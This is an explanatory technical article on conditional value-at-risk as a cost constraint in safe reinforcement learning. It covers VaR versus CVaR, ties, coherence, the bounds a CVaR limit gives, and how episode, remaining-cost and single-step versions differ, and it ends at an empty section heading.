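# Conditional value-at-risk as a cost constraint in safe reinforcement learning, and its limits with multimodal and heavy-tailed costs

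## Cost constraints in reinforcement learning and the definition of CVaR

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the average loss over a specified worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. It comes from finance, where it describes a portfolio's losses on its worst days. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use it to limit the harm an agent does in its worst runs. The older and still more common practice is to limit only the average harm across all runs.

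Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or the time runs out.

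In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is a non-negative number that measures harm or rule-breaking. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment. Subtracting the cost from the reward would require the designer to decide in advance how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, which few people can do. A limit on total harm is usually easier to state.

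### A robot with a budget

In Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, a robot drives around an arena, earns reward for reaching goals, and has to keep out of hazards on the way. According to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), each kind of violation that a task counts adds 1 to the cost of a step on which it occurs, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget, written d, is 25. If the task counts only one kind of violation, the robot may therefore be in a hazard for up to 25 of the 1,000 steps, whether those steps are consecutive or spread across the episode.

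The total cost of one episode is the cost return:

C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁

where T is the number of steps. C is a random quantity. Each episode starts in a new layout, the policy may choose its actions partly by chance, and the surroundings may respond unpredictably, so the same policy can cost 0 in one episode and 80 in the next. A policy has a whole distribution of cost returns. (Kushwaha and colleagues use "cost return" for the expected total. The difference matters, because an expectation has no tail.)

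Put together, the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, costs and budget make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. Its standard problem, with R for the total reward of an episode, is

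maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Altman proved that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy does not depend on time, though it may have to randomise. For example, a cautious action might keep the expected cost below the limit and a bold one might exceed it, while a suitable mixture of the two meets it exactly. This is sensible if only the average cost matters, but if the policy randomises at a fork early in the episode, it can produce one cluster of low-cost episodes and another of high-cost ones.

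### Why the mean is not enough

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the problem with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 100, four times the budget.

The constraint E[C] ≤ d does not distinguish this policy from one that costs exactly 10 every time, and neither does any training method that uses only the gap between mean cost and budget. The constraint also permits more extreme cases. A mean budget of 25 allows one episode in forty to be in a hazard for all 1,000 steps, provided the other thirty-nine cost nothing. In practice, some policies trained on mean cost do have large tails.

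### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

To talk about the bad episodes one first has to say which they are. Fix a risk level α, the fraction of episodes to worry about; α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. Let F(z) be the probability that C is at most z. Value-at-risk (VaR) is then

VaR(C) = the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ 1 − α,

which is the (1 − α)-quantile of C, the cost at which the worst fraction begins. A reader who turns to the finance papers will find a confidence level where α stands here, so that 0.9 there corresponds to α = 0.1, and will sometimes find the letter α doing another job altogether.

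Requiring VaR(C) ≤ d is the same as requiring that C exceed d with probability at most α, which engineers call a chance constraint. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider this constraint particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

The 90/10 example shows the weakness. Exactly 90% of the episodes cost nothing, so F(0) = 0.9 and the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. The policy therefore passes a VaR limit of 25, or even of 0. The VaR would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each instead of 100, because it marks where the worst fraction begins and does not measure the costs beyond that point. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found the same problem in a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. One hedged version gained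 at least 205,927 with probability 0.95, but lost 1,183,040 on average in the remaining 5% of cases.

CVaR is the average over the worst fraction itself:

CVaR(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the cost that a fraction u of the episodes do not exceed. The graph of F⁻¹ shows the episodes' costs in increasing order along an interval of length one. The integral adds up the costs over the last stretch of length α, and dividing by α gives their average. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, the estimate is the mean of the ten highest costs.

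For the 90/10 policy, the result is 100, as it should be. For any α up to 0.1, the worst fraction consists only of episodes that cost 100, so CVaR is 100. Beyond that, zero-cost episodes also enter the average and CVaR falls to 10/α, which is 50 for the worst fifth and 25 for the worst two-fifths. At α = 1, the worst fraction includes every episode, so CVaR is the ordinary mean of 10. VaR instead jumps from 100 to 0 as α reaches 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, proved that CVaR changes continuously with the risk level for any distribution.

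The jump also makes VaR hard to estimate from a sample. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that when a gap in the distribution sits exactly at the chosen level, as the gap between 0 and 100 does here, the sample quantile does not converge. It keeps moving between the two ends of the gap however many episodes one collects. The average of the worst fraction of the sample does converge to CVaR with probability 1 if the mean cost is finite, but this does not guarantee that it converges quickly.

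### CVaR as a minimum

The integral is a good definition and an awkward thing to optimise, because the set of worst episodes changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution in the 1999 paper was a second expression for the same number:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α }

where (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds ν, or zero if it does not.

An insurance story helps to explain why this works. Suppose someone must set aside a sum ν before each episode, and pays a surcharge on any cost beyond it. With α = 0.1, each unit of excess is charged at ten. Raising ν by one unit costs one unit for certain and saves ten units in those episodes where the cost still exceeds ν. The move pays as long as that happens more than a tenth of the time, and stops paying once it happens less often. So the best ν is the point that C exceeds with probability exactly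 α, which is the VaR. In symbols, the derivative of the expression with respect to ν is

1 − P(C > ν)/α,

which is zero when P(C > ν) = α. And at that ν the second term is the average excess over ν within the worst fraction, so adding ν back gives the average cost of the worst fraction. That is CVaR.

For the 90/10 policy at α = 0.1, the expression is ν + 0.1 × (100 − ν)/0.1, which equals 100 for every ν from 0 to 100. The minimum is the correct CVaR, but every ν in that interval attains it. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that in such cases the VaR is the left end of the interval, here 0. At α = 0.2, the expression becomes 50 + ν/2 on the same interval, and only ν = 0 attains the minimum of 50.

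The formula contains an ordinary expectation, which we can estimate with sample averages. We don't need to find the VaR first, because it comes out as a by-product. Every ν gives a value at least as large as CVaR, so a policy satisfies CVaR(C) ≤ d exactly when some ν makes the expression at most d. An algorithm can therefore adjust ν alongside the policy, as Chow and colleagues do.

### Ties at the threshold

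Textbooks and papers often describe CVaR as "the mean cost above the VaR", which is correct for a continuous distribution. It can be wrong for the robot task, where costs are whole numbers and many episodes have the same cost, because the worst fraction of episodes may include only some of those tied at the VaR.

Suppose that α = 0.1 and that, of 100 equally likely episodes, 85 cost 0, ten cost 10 and five cost 50. The worst ten episodes are the five that cost 50 and five of those that cost 10. The CVaR is their average cost, (5 × 50 + 5 × 10)/10 = 30. The VaR is 10, since 85% of episodes cost less than 10 and 95% cost 10 or less.

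| Quantity | Episodes in the average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strictly above the VaR | 5 | 50 |
| CVaR | 10 | 30 |
| Mean at or above the VaR | 15 | 23.3 |

CVaR here should average over the worst tenth of the episodes, but one version of the gloss averages over a twentieth and overstates the risk, while the other averages over three-twentieths and understates it. With a budget of 25, the second version would accept a policy that breaks the constraint. The minimisation formula needs no adjustment. Its minimum is 10 + 0.05 × 40/0.1 = 30, at ν = 10, and it gives 30.5 at both ν = 9 and ν = 11.

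The correct procedure, according to Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper, is to split the "atom" of probability at the VaR and count only as much of it as is needed to fill the worst fraction α. CVaR is then a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the costs strictly above it, with equal weights in the example (half of 10 plus half of 50). If the highest cost alone has a probability greater than α, the VaR and CVaR both equal that cost, and there are no costs above the VaR to average. The 1999 paper avoided these cases by assuming a distribution without jumps. Tetteh and Fleming credit the 1999 paper with a definition that handles ties, but that definition is in the 2002 paper.

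### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk ought to have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Restated for costs:

- Monotonicity: if one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation: adding a fixed cost of 5 to every episode adds 5 to the risk.
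- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR has the first three but lacks subadditivity, which we can show by adapting Acerbi and Tasche's example of two risky bonds. Suppose the robot gets stuck in a hazard in 6% of episodes and against an obstacle in a different 6%, at a cost of 50 each time. At α = 0.1, the VaR of the hazard cost is 0 because 94% of episodes have no hazard cost, and the VaR of the obstacle cost is 0 for the same reason. But 12% of episodes have one or the other, so the VaR of the total cost is 50, which is more than the sum of the two separate VaRs.

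This happens because VaR does not reflect a bad event whose probability is below α, and two such events can have a combined probability above α. CVaR includes the cost of each event in its average over the worst tenth of episodes. Out of 100 episodes, the ten with the highest hazard costs include six at 50 and four at 0, so the CVaR for hazards is 30. The CVaR for obstacles is also 30. The total cost has a CVaR of 50, which is less than the sum of 60. The faulty definition of CVaR as the "mean at or above the VaR" fails here just as VaR does, since it gives 3 for each part and 50 for the total.

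CVaR can never fail in this way. The proof is short, and Acerbi and Tasche give it in full. In the worst tenth of episodes by total cost, the average hazard cost cannot exceed the average in the worst tenth by hazard cost, because that tenth has the highest hazard costs by definition. The same is true for obstacles. Adding the two inequalities gives subadditivity.

Subadditivity matters in safe reinforcement learning because the cost is often a sum over several kinds of violation. If each kind has its own CVaR limit, the sum of those limits bounds the CVaR of the total cost. The sum of separate VaR limits may not bound the VaR of the total. VaR is also subadditive when costs follow a normal distribution, because both measures then equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (1.28 for VaR and 1.75 for CVaR at α = 0.1).

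### From finance to reinforcement learning

Rockafellar and Uryasev circulated their formula in 1999 and published it in 2000, for portfolios and hedging. They did not invent the quantity, which insurers already knew as mean excess loss or mean shortfall; their advance was a practical way to optimise it. (Acerbi and Tasche showed that the "expected shortfall" of the finance literature, in their definition, is the same thing as CVaR.) Its use as a constraint came almost at once. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, extended the method to maximising expected return under CVaR limits, and tried it on the stocks of the S&P 100. By the account of Chow and colleagues, CVaR reached Markov decision processes from about 2006, with exact solutions that only worked for fairly small problems, and sampling-based learning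 methods followed from about 2010. Nearly all of that work made risk part of the objective and did not set a limit on it. Chow and Ghavamzadeh put the limit into reinforcement learning in a 2014 paper, which the 2015 work generalises, with a Lagrangian method for training the policy. Their problem minimises one expected cost, which plays the part of negative reward, while bounding the CVaR of a second. With rewards it reads

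maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(C) ≤ d.

At α = 1, the CVaR constraint is the original constraint on mean cost. CVaR never decreases as α shrinks, so lowering α makes the constraint at least as strict.

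## What a CVaR constraint guarantees and what it leaves out

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. This also limits the mean cost and the probability of going over budget. Because costs are never negative, it puts a tighter limit on the probability of very costly episodes. But it does not cap the cost of any single episode, and policies with very different worst cases can have the same CVaR. Even knowing the cost distribution exactly would not change this.

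### Three bounds

If CVaR(C) ≤ d at risk level α, then:

- Mean bound: E[C] ≤ d.
- Over-budget bound: P(C > d) ≤ α.
- Large-cost bound: P(C ≥ t) ≤ αd/t for every t above d.

A limit on the CVaR also limits the mean cost, because the CVaR is the average over the costliest fraction α of episodes, which cannot be lower than the average over all episodes. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) shows this by writing the mean as α times the CVaR plus 1 − α times the average cost of the remaining episodes. Each remaining episode costs at most the VaR, which is at most the CVaR, so the mean is also at most the CVaR. For α below 1, the two are equal only if every episode costs the same.

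The constraint keeps the probability of going over the budget d strictly below α. If a fraction α or more of the episodes cost more than d, the worst fraction α would consist entirely of such episodes, so its average would be above d, which contradicts the constraint.

To prove the large-cost bound, let p be the probability that an episode costs t or more, where t is above d. By the argument just given, p is less than α, so all of these episodes belong to the worst α fraction. They contribute at least pt to its total cost, and the other episodes in it contribute at least zero. The total is α × CVaR, which is at most αd, so pt ≤ αd.

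This bound is Markov's inequality applied to the tail. With a mean budget of d over all episodes, the same inequality gives only P(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t, which is weaker by a factor of 1/α. For example, a CVaR budget of 25 at α = 0.1 lets the robot spend all 1,000 steps in a hazard in at most one episode in 400, compared with one in 40 under a mean budget of 25.

Only the large-cost bound requires costs to be non-negative. Suppose a designer subtracts credit for good behaviour from the cost, so that an episode costs 1,000 with probability 0.05 and −1,000 otherwise. At α = 0.1, half of the worst tenth costs 1,000 and the other half −1,000, so the CVaR is zero. It stays at zero if both amounts are multiplied by a thousand. Herdegen and colleagues use a similar example to show that expected shortfall, the finance term for CVaR, can miss arbitrarily large losses when gains offset them. They also show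 that this cannot happen to a position that contains only losses. The criticism therefore does not apply to safe reinforcement learning as long as designers do not subtract such credits from the cost.

Because costs are non-negative, the mean also bounds CVaR from above. The total cost of the worst fraction α of episodes cannot exceed the total cost of all episodes, so α × CVaR ≤ E[C]. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, every policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less satisfies the CVaR constraint, and every policy with a mean above 25 violates it. For means between 2.5 and 25, whether a policy satisfies the constraint depends on how its cost is distributed.

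None of the bounds ensures that every episode stays within budget. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" if its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25, and they point out that this criterion has the same limitation.

### Three policies with a CVaR of 25

We can compare three policies under that criterion. The one-in-ten policy costs 25 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest. The one-in-a-hundred policy costs 250 in a hundredth of its episodes and nothing in the rest. The constant policy costs 25 in every episode.

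| Policy | Mean cost | P(C > 25) | Highest cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten | 2.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| One-in-a-hundred | 2.5 | 0.01 | 250 | 25 |
| Constant | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

In 100 typical episodes of the one-in-a-hundred policy, one has a cost of 250 and the other 99 have zero cost, so the ten worst average 25.

The faulty definition of CVaR as the "mean at or above the VaR" would give only 2.5 for the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies, because their VaR is 0. Recent papers on safe reinforcement learning still use this definition, including *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026).

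The one-in-a-hundred policy attains the large-cost bound exactly. At t = 250 the bound is 0.1 × 25/250 = 0.01, which is the probability that this policy costs 250. The bound can't be improved at any other t either, since a policy that costs t with probability αd/t and nothing otherwise always has a CVaR of d. For example, a cost of 2,500 in one episode in a thousand gives a CVaR of 25, and so does a cost of 25,000 in one in ten thousand. The constraint therefore sets no maximum on the cost of an episode, and any maximum must come from the task.

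### Costs below the VaR

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also writes CVaR as a weighted average of the quantiles of C, with weight zero below level 1 − α and 1/α above it. CVaR therefore gives no information about ordinary episodes, which have zero weight, or about the spread of costs within the tail, where all quantiles have equal weight.

CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 25 for both the one-in-ten and constant policies. It ignores the other nine-tenths, where the one-in-ten policy has zero cost and the constant policy has a cost of 25 per episode. Over a thousand episodes, the total cost is about 2,500 for the one-in-ten policy and exactly 25,000 for the constant policy.

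This matters if harm accumulates, for instance when many robots wear down the same floor. The designer should then also limit the mean cost. Otherwise it is fairly benign, because the cost of an ordinary episode cannot exceed the VaR, which is at most the CVaR and so at most d, the budget the designer chose.

### Costs inside the tail

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost in the tail, but not how costs are distributed around that average. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020) write in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, "does not distinguish across different tail behaviors with the same mean". *Viewing Risk Measures as Information* (2011) illustrates this with three loss distributions that all have an expected shortfall of 10. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, probability is flat in one, rising in another and falling in the third.

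Losses with the same CVaR at one level can differ only slightly further into the tail. Burzoni and colleagues compare two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.0025, their CVaRs are about 1.39 and 1.55. The difference is small because extreme values of a normal distribution become rare so quickly that there is little room for a disastrous loss that the CVaR doesn't reveal. The costs of the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies are not restricted in this way, and their worst values differ by a factor of ten.

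A CVaR constraint also lets a policy offset a higher cost in its worst episode with lower costs in milder ones. Suppose the ten worst of 100 equally likely episodes include one with a cost of 205 and nine with a cost of 5, for an average of 25. If training reduces the nine smaller costs to zero, the largest can rise to 250 and the policy still satisfies the constraint. An agent that maximises reward will make this exchange whenever it increases reward, because the constraint permits it.

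CVaR is the mean cost within the tail, so it has the weakness for which people criticise the mean, which is that it can stay the same when bad outcomes become rarer but more severe. This qualifies the statement in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that CVaR is sensitive to extreme outcomes and heavy tails. If the cost of the rare episodes doubles from 250 to 500, the CVaR doubles from 25 to 50, but if their probability also halves, the CVaR stays at 25.

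People choose CVaR over the mean because they think concentrated harm is worse than the same amount spread thinly, and it is hard to see why this should stop being true beyond the VaR. Yet CVaR averages the costs there. One could defend this averaging by arguing that if a cost of 250 is ten times as bad as a cost of 25, a 1% chance of 250 is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of 25, but that argument would equally justify limiting only the mean over all episodes.

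A better reply is to give disasters a higher cost. By the large-cost bound, a failure that costs M has probability at most αd/M, so with α = 0.1 and d = 25, a cost of 250,000 limits it to one episode in 100,000. This works only for disasters the designer has thought of, and costs that large and rare are hard to learn from. The designer also can't make the cost infinite. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) warns that CVaR constraints may then become vacuous. A policy that fails once in a million episodes and one that fails every other episode would both have an infinite CVaR.

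### CVaR as a curve over α

At a smaller risk level, the difference between the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies becomes visible:

| Policy | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten | 2.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One-in-a-hundred | 2.5 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| Constant | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The two policies that usually cost nothing both have a CVaR of 2.5/α at every risk level α from 0.1 to 1, so no α in that range distinguishes them. At α = 0.01, their CVaRs are 25 and 250. But lowering α leaves the same problem for rarer, larger costs. A policy that costs 2,500 in one episode in a thousand also has a CVaR of 250 at α = 0.01.

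The whole curve leaves nothing out. Multiply CVaR by α to get the total contribution of the worst fraction to the mean cost. If α grows slightly, the worst fraction takes in a few more episodes, each costing about as much as the VaR, so the slope of this total is the VaR at that level:

d(α × CVaR)/dα = F⁻¹(1 − α).

(The d on the left is the derivative sign, not the budget.) The curve therefore determines every quantile, and so the distribution. For the one-in-a-hundred policy, the total rises with slope 250 until α = 0.01 and then stays flat at 2.5, so the worst hundredth of episodes cost 250 each and the others cost nothing. *Integrated quantile functions* (Gushchin and Borzykh, 2017) proves the result for general distributions, including those with gaps, where the slopes on the two sides of a kink give the two ends of the gap. For non-negative costs the mean must be finite, because otherwise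 CVaR is infinite at every risk level and the curve contains no information.

The curve also shows when one policy is at least as safe as another by any reasonable measure of harm, meaning one that rises with cost at a constant or growing rate. Gushchin and Borzykh prove a well-known theorem which implies that a policy's expected harm is no higher than another's under every such measure exactly when its CVaR is no higher at every α. The one-in-ten policy meets this condition against both of the others, but the constraint at α = 0.1 treats all three alike.

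The constant and one-in-a-hundred policies can't be ranked this way, because their CVaR curves cross at α = 0.1. If harm is proportional to cost, the constant policy is ten times worse. If harm is proportional to the square of the cost, the two are equal, with an expected square of 625 each. If it is proportional to the cube, the one-in-a-hundred policy is ten times worse. Their equal CVaRs are therefore a defensible compromise. The tie between the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies is much harder to defend, because it requires harm to be exactly proportional to cost, at least between 0 and 250.

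Burzoni and colleagues compared two points on this curve using daily returns of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from January 1999 to June 2020. For most of that time, the average loss on the worst 1% of days exceeded that on the worst 5% by roughly one percentage point or less. The gap was visibly wider around 2000, 2008 and early 2020. These estimates come from a model of changing volatility, in which the gap tends to widen whenever volatility rises, so they are weak evidence that the tail changed shape. But they show that when markets are in trouble, a limit at one level can be a poor guide to losses further out in the tail.

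One can also fix a cost and read off the curve the α at which the CVaR equals it. This α is the buffered probability of exceedance, used in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018). For the one-in-a-hundred policy and a cost of 50, it is 0.05, five times the plain probability of exceeding 50, because the tail must include four zero-cost episodes for each one at 250 before its average falls to 50.

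### The case for a single number

To control the whole curve, a designer would have to specify an acceptable cost at every risk level. A CVaR constraint needs only a budget and one risk level, α, and the designer can add limits at a few more levels if one is not enough.

CVaR, also called expected shortfall, can also be justified from first principles. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) assume an aversion to concentration, which means roughly that a combination of risks should not count as safer because their worst outcomes coincide. They prove that expected shortfall is the only family of measures that satisfies this requirement and three standard ones (monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition). Anyone who rejects averaging over the tail must therefore reject at least one of the four. But the aversion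 to concentration concerns portfolios held together. It has some relevance when an episode's cost adds up several kinds of violation, but less to whether one disaster is worse than ten mild episodes.

The most practical argument concerns chance constraints, which limit the probability of going over budget. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that checking such a constraint by simulation takes many samples when α is small, and that the set of decisions satisfying it may not be convex, so a mixture of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable. They therefore look for a stricter condition that is easier to handle.

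Their method starts from a function of the cost that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the cost exceeds d. The mean of such a function is at least P(C > d), so keeping the mean below α is enough. For the problem to stay convex, the function should be convex and never decrease. The tightest choice is a ramp,

(1 + (C − d)/s)⁺,

which is zero up to d − s, reaches 1 at d and continues in a straight line. If we require its mean to be at most α, multiply by s and write ν for d − s, the condition becomes

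ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α ≤ d.

This is the minimisation formula for CVaR with the budget on the right-hand side. Among the convex conditions that Nemirovski and Shapiro consider, the CVaR constraint is therefore the least strict one that guarantees the chance constraint.

A CVaR constraint can still be too strict. A policy with a cost of 30 in 9% of episodes and zero otherwise meets the chance constraint P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 27, which exceeds the limit of 25. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), CVaR approximations are often overly conservative in practice and give significantly worse objective values than reformulations with binary variables. In reinforcement learning, this would mean lower reward. But the chance constraint would also accept a cost of 1,000 in 9% of episodes, which few designers would want.

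This advantage disappears when failure is all-or-nothing. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, find CVaR constraints unintuitive in such cases and prefer to limit VaR. An example shows why. Suppose a failed episode has a cost of 1 and any other has a cost of 0. If the failure probability p is at most α, the CVaR is p/α, so a budget of 0.5 at α = 0.1 means p ≤ 0.05, a number that appears nowhere in the constraint. With a budget of 1, every policy would satisfy the constraint. The mean cost is p, so an ordinary limit on the mean limits the failure probability directly.

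Convexity is less useful in reinforcement learning than in finance. Royset (2022), in the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, which calls CVaR the "superquantile", notes that if the quantity of interest is convex in the decision, the resulting optimisation problem is commonly convex too. This helps an investor, who can put half the money into each of two portfolios and lose the average of their losses in every scenario. If a robot could average the costs of the constant and one-in-a-hundred policies in this way, its cost would be 137.5 in one episode in a hundred and 12.5 in the others, and its CVaR would still be 25.

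But a robot can only choose between the two policies, for example by flipping a coin before each episode. The cost is then 250 in 0.5% of episodes, 25 in 50% and 0 in the rest. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 0.5% at 250 and another 9.5% at 25, which gives a CVaR of 36.25. The reason is in the minimisation formula that Chow and colleagues use for training. For a fixed ν, the expression for the mixture is the average of the expressions for the two policies, but each policy can use the ν that minimises its own expression, while the mixture has to use one ν for both. An agent that chooses at random between two policies can therefore violate a CVaR constraint that each policy satisfies, which cannot happen with a limit on the mean.

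## Which cost is bounded: whole episodes, remaining cost or single steps

So far, C has been the total cost of a whole episode. Papers that impose "a CVaR constraint" do not always mean this total, and a policy can satisfy one version of the constraint while badly violating another. There are four versions:

- Episode: the CVaR of an episode's total cost, counted from its start.
- Remaining cost: the CVaR of the cost still to come, at every state and action the agent visits.
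- Single step: the CVaR of the cost of one step, picked at random from the steps the policy takes in the long run.
- Nested: a CVaR taken at the last step, then again at the step before it, and so on back to the start.

### Whole episodes and remaining cost

Chow and colleagues bound the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, which protects against bad episodes and fits a budget stated per episode. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, instead call a policy safe if the CVaR of the remaining cost is at most d at every step. This protects the agent even in dangerous situations it rarely reaches. It is also convenient because cost critics usually predict remaining cost.

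A policy can satisfy the constraint on whole episodes but violate the one on remaining cost. Suppose that in 1% of episodes the robot slides into a corner where it is certain to incur a cost of 100, and that all other episodes cost nothing. At α = 0.1 the episode CVaR is 10, well within a budget of 25. But once the robot is in the corner, the remaining cost is 100, which exceeds the budget. If every policy has some chance of reaching the corner, none can satisfy the remaining-cost constraint.

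With random starting states, the remaining-cost constraint is not necessarily stricter than the whole-episode constraint, even though it also applies at the first step, when the remaining cost is the whole episode's cost. Suppose half of all layouts force a cost of exactly 25, and the other half have a 1% chance of a cost of 250. The CVaR from each starting state is 25, but the CVaR over all episodes is 36.25, as it was for the robot that flipped a coin between two policies.

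In practice, the method of Yang and colleagues adjusts the weight on cost according to the average gap between the CVaR and the budget over states stored from earlier runs, rather than checking each state separately. They acknowledge that the constraint should apply to starting states, but argue that every visited state can count as one when discounting is strong or episodes are very long. They add that using visited states also works well when neither condition holds.

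### What discounting does to a budget

Discounting multiplies a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues discount so that the agent can learn one value function instead of a separate one for each time step. Chow and colleagues discount in their CVaR constraint because early costs matter more in many financial and marketing applications. They leave discounting out of their chance constraint because, in engineering, a future threat is often as important as a present one. That argument applies just as well to a CVaR constraint on a robot.

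A discounted cost needs a discounted budget. For episodes of T steps, Yang and colleagues use

d × (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T).

For two simulated robot tasks, they use γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and d = 25, which gives a new budget of about 2.5. The formula assumes that cost builds up evenly over the episode. They note that this is not strictly correct and that the early steps often incur no cost.

The timing matters a lot. Each of the four robots in the table behaves the same way in every episode and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard. Because each robot's cost does not vary between episodes, its CVaR equals that cost at any α.

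| Steps in a hazard | Actual cost | Discounted cost from the start | Discounted remaining cost, averaged over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 3 | 2.97 | 0.006 |
| First 25 | 25 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Last 25 | 25 | 0.001 | 2.5 |
| Last 633 | 633 | 2.497 | 63 |

If costs are discounted from the start of the episode, a robot that spends its first three steps in a hazard exceeds a budget of 2.5, while one that spends its last 633 steps in a hazard stays within it. An undiscounted cost of 25 counts as 22.2 if it occurs at the start of the episode and as 0.001 if it occurs at the end.

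The last column is closer to what Yang and colleagues' training method checks, and there the bias is reversed. A late cost counts in the remaining cost of many earlier steps, while a cost at the first step counts only once. Twenty-five late hazard steps come to 2.5, as the conversion is meant to give, but 25 early ones come to only 0.3. This supports their view that the conversion is approximately right for their method, provided costs rarely come early. The conversion would be badly wrong for a method that checks only the start of the episode.

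With a CVaR constraint, discounting also changes which episodes count as the worst. Suppose a tenth of episodes begin with three hazard steps, another tenth end with 633 hazard steps, and the rest cost nothing. The episodes with three hazard steps are then the worst tenth by discounted cost. It is therefore important to test a trained policy on undiscounted total cost, whether or not training used discounting.

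### Single steps

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to the cost of a single step drawn at random from the run. Step k, counting from 0, is drawn with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. Without discounting, every step of an episode would be equally likely. They chose this formulation partly because it makes the Lagrangian training method exact under certain conditions.

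A single-step constraint limits how bad any one step can be, so it suits quantities such as speed, which Lee and colleagues limit in simulated walking robots. One robot might incur a cost of 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps, while another incurs 25 in a single collision and nothing otherwise. Both have a total cost of 25 in every episode, so an episode constraint doesn't distinguish them. But the CVaR over the worst thousandth of steps is 0.025 for the first robot and 25 for the second.

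An episode constraint can also detect costs that are concentrated in a few episodes, which a single-step constraint misses. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each step in a hazard costs 1. One robot is in a hazard at every fortieth step, and another is in a hazard for the whole of every fortieth episode. For both, 2.5% of steps cost 1, so the single-step CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.25, but their episode CVaRs are 25 and 250 respectively. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of single-step cost instead of constraining it, and they acknowledge that it does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters.

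If each step costs either 0 or 1, the single-step version adds little to an ordinary limit on the mean, just as with all-or-nothing failures. A limit of 0.25 at α = 0.1 allows at most 2.5% of steps to cost 1. The navigation tasks of Lee and colleagues have costs of this kind. Their agents incurred no cost in the last ten evaluation episodes of each of four tasks, although in one task the reward was only 2.58, compared with 24.29 for an unconstrained agent. A policy with no cost satisfies every version of the constraint, so these results can't show which version works best.

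Lee and colleagues also argue that at a small enough α, their measure is more sensitive than discounted totals to rare harm far in the future. This is true, but α may have to be tiny. With γ = 0.99, the last 25 of 1,000 steps together have a probability of about 0.000012, so α would have to be about one in 80,000 for them to make up the whole tail.

### CVaR applied again at each step

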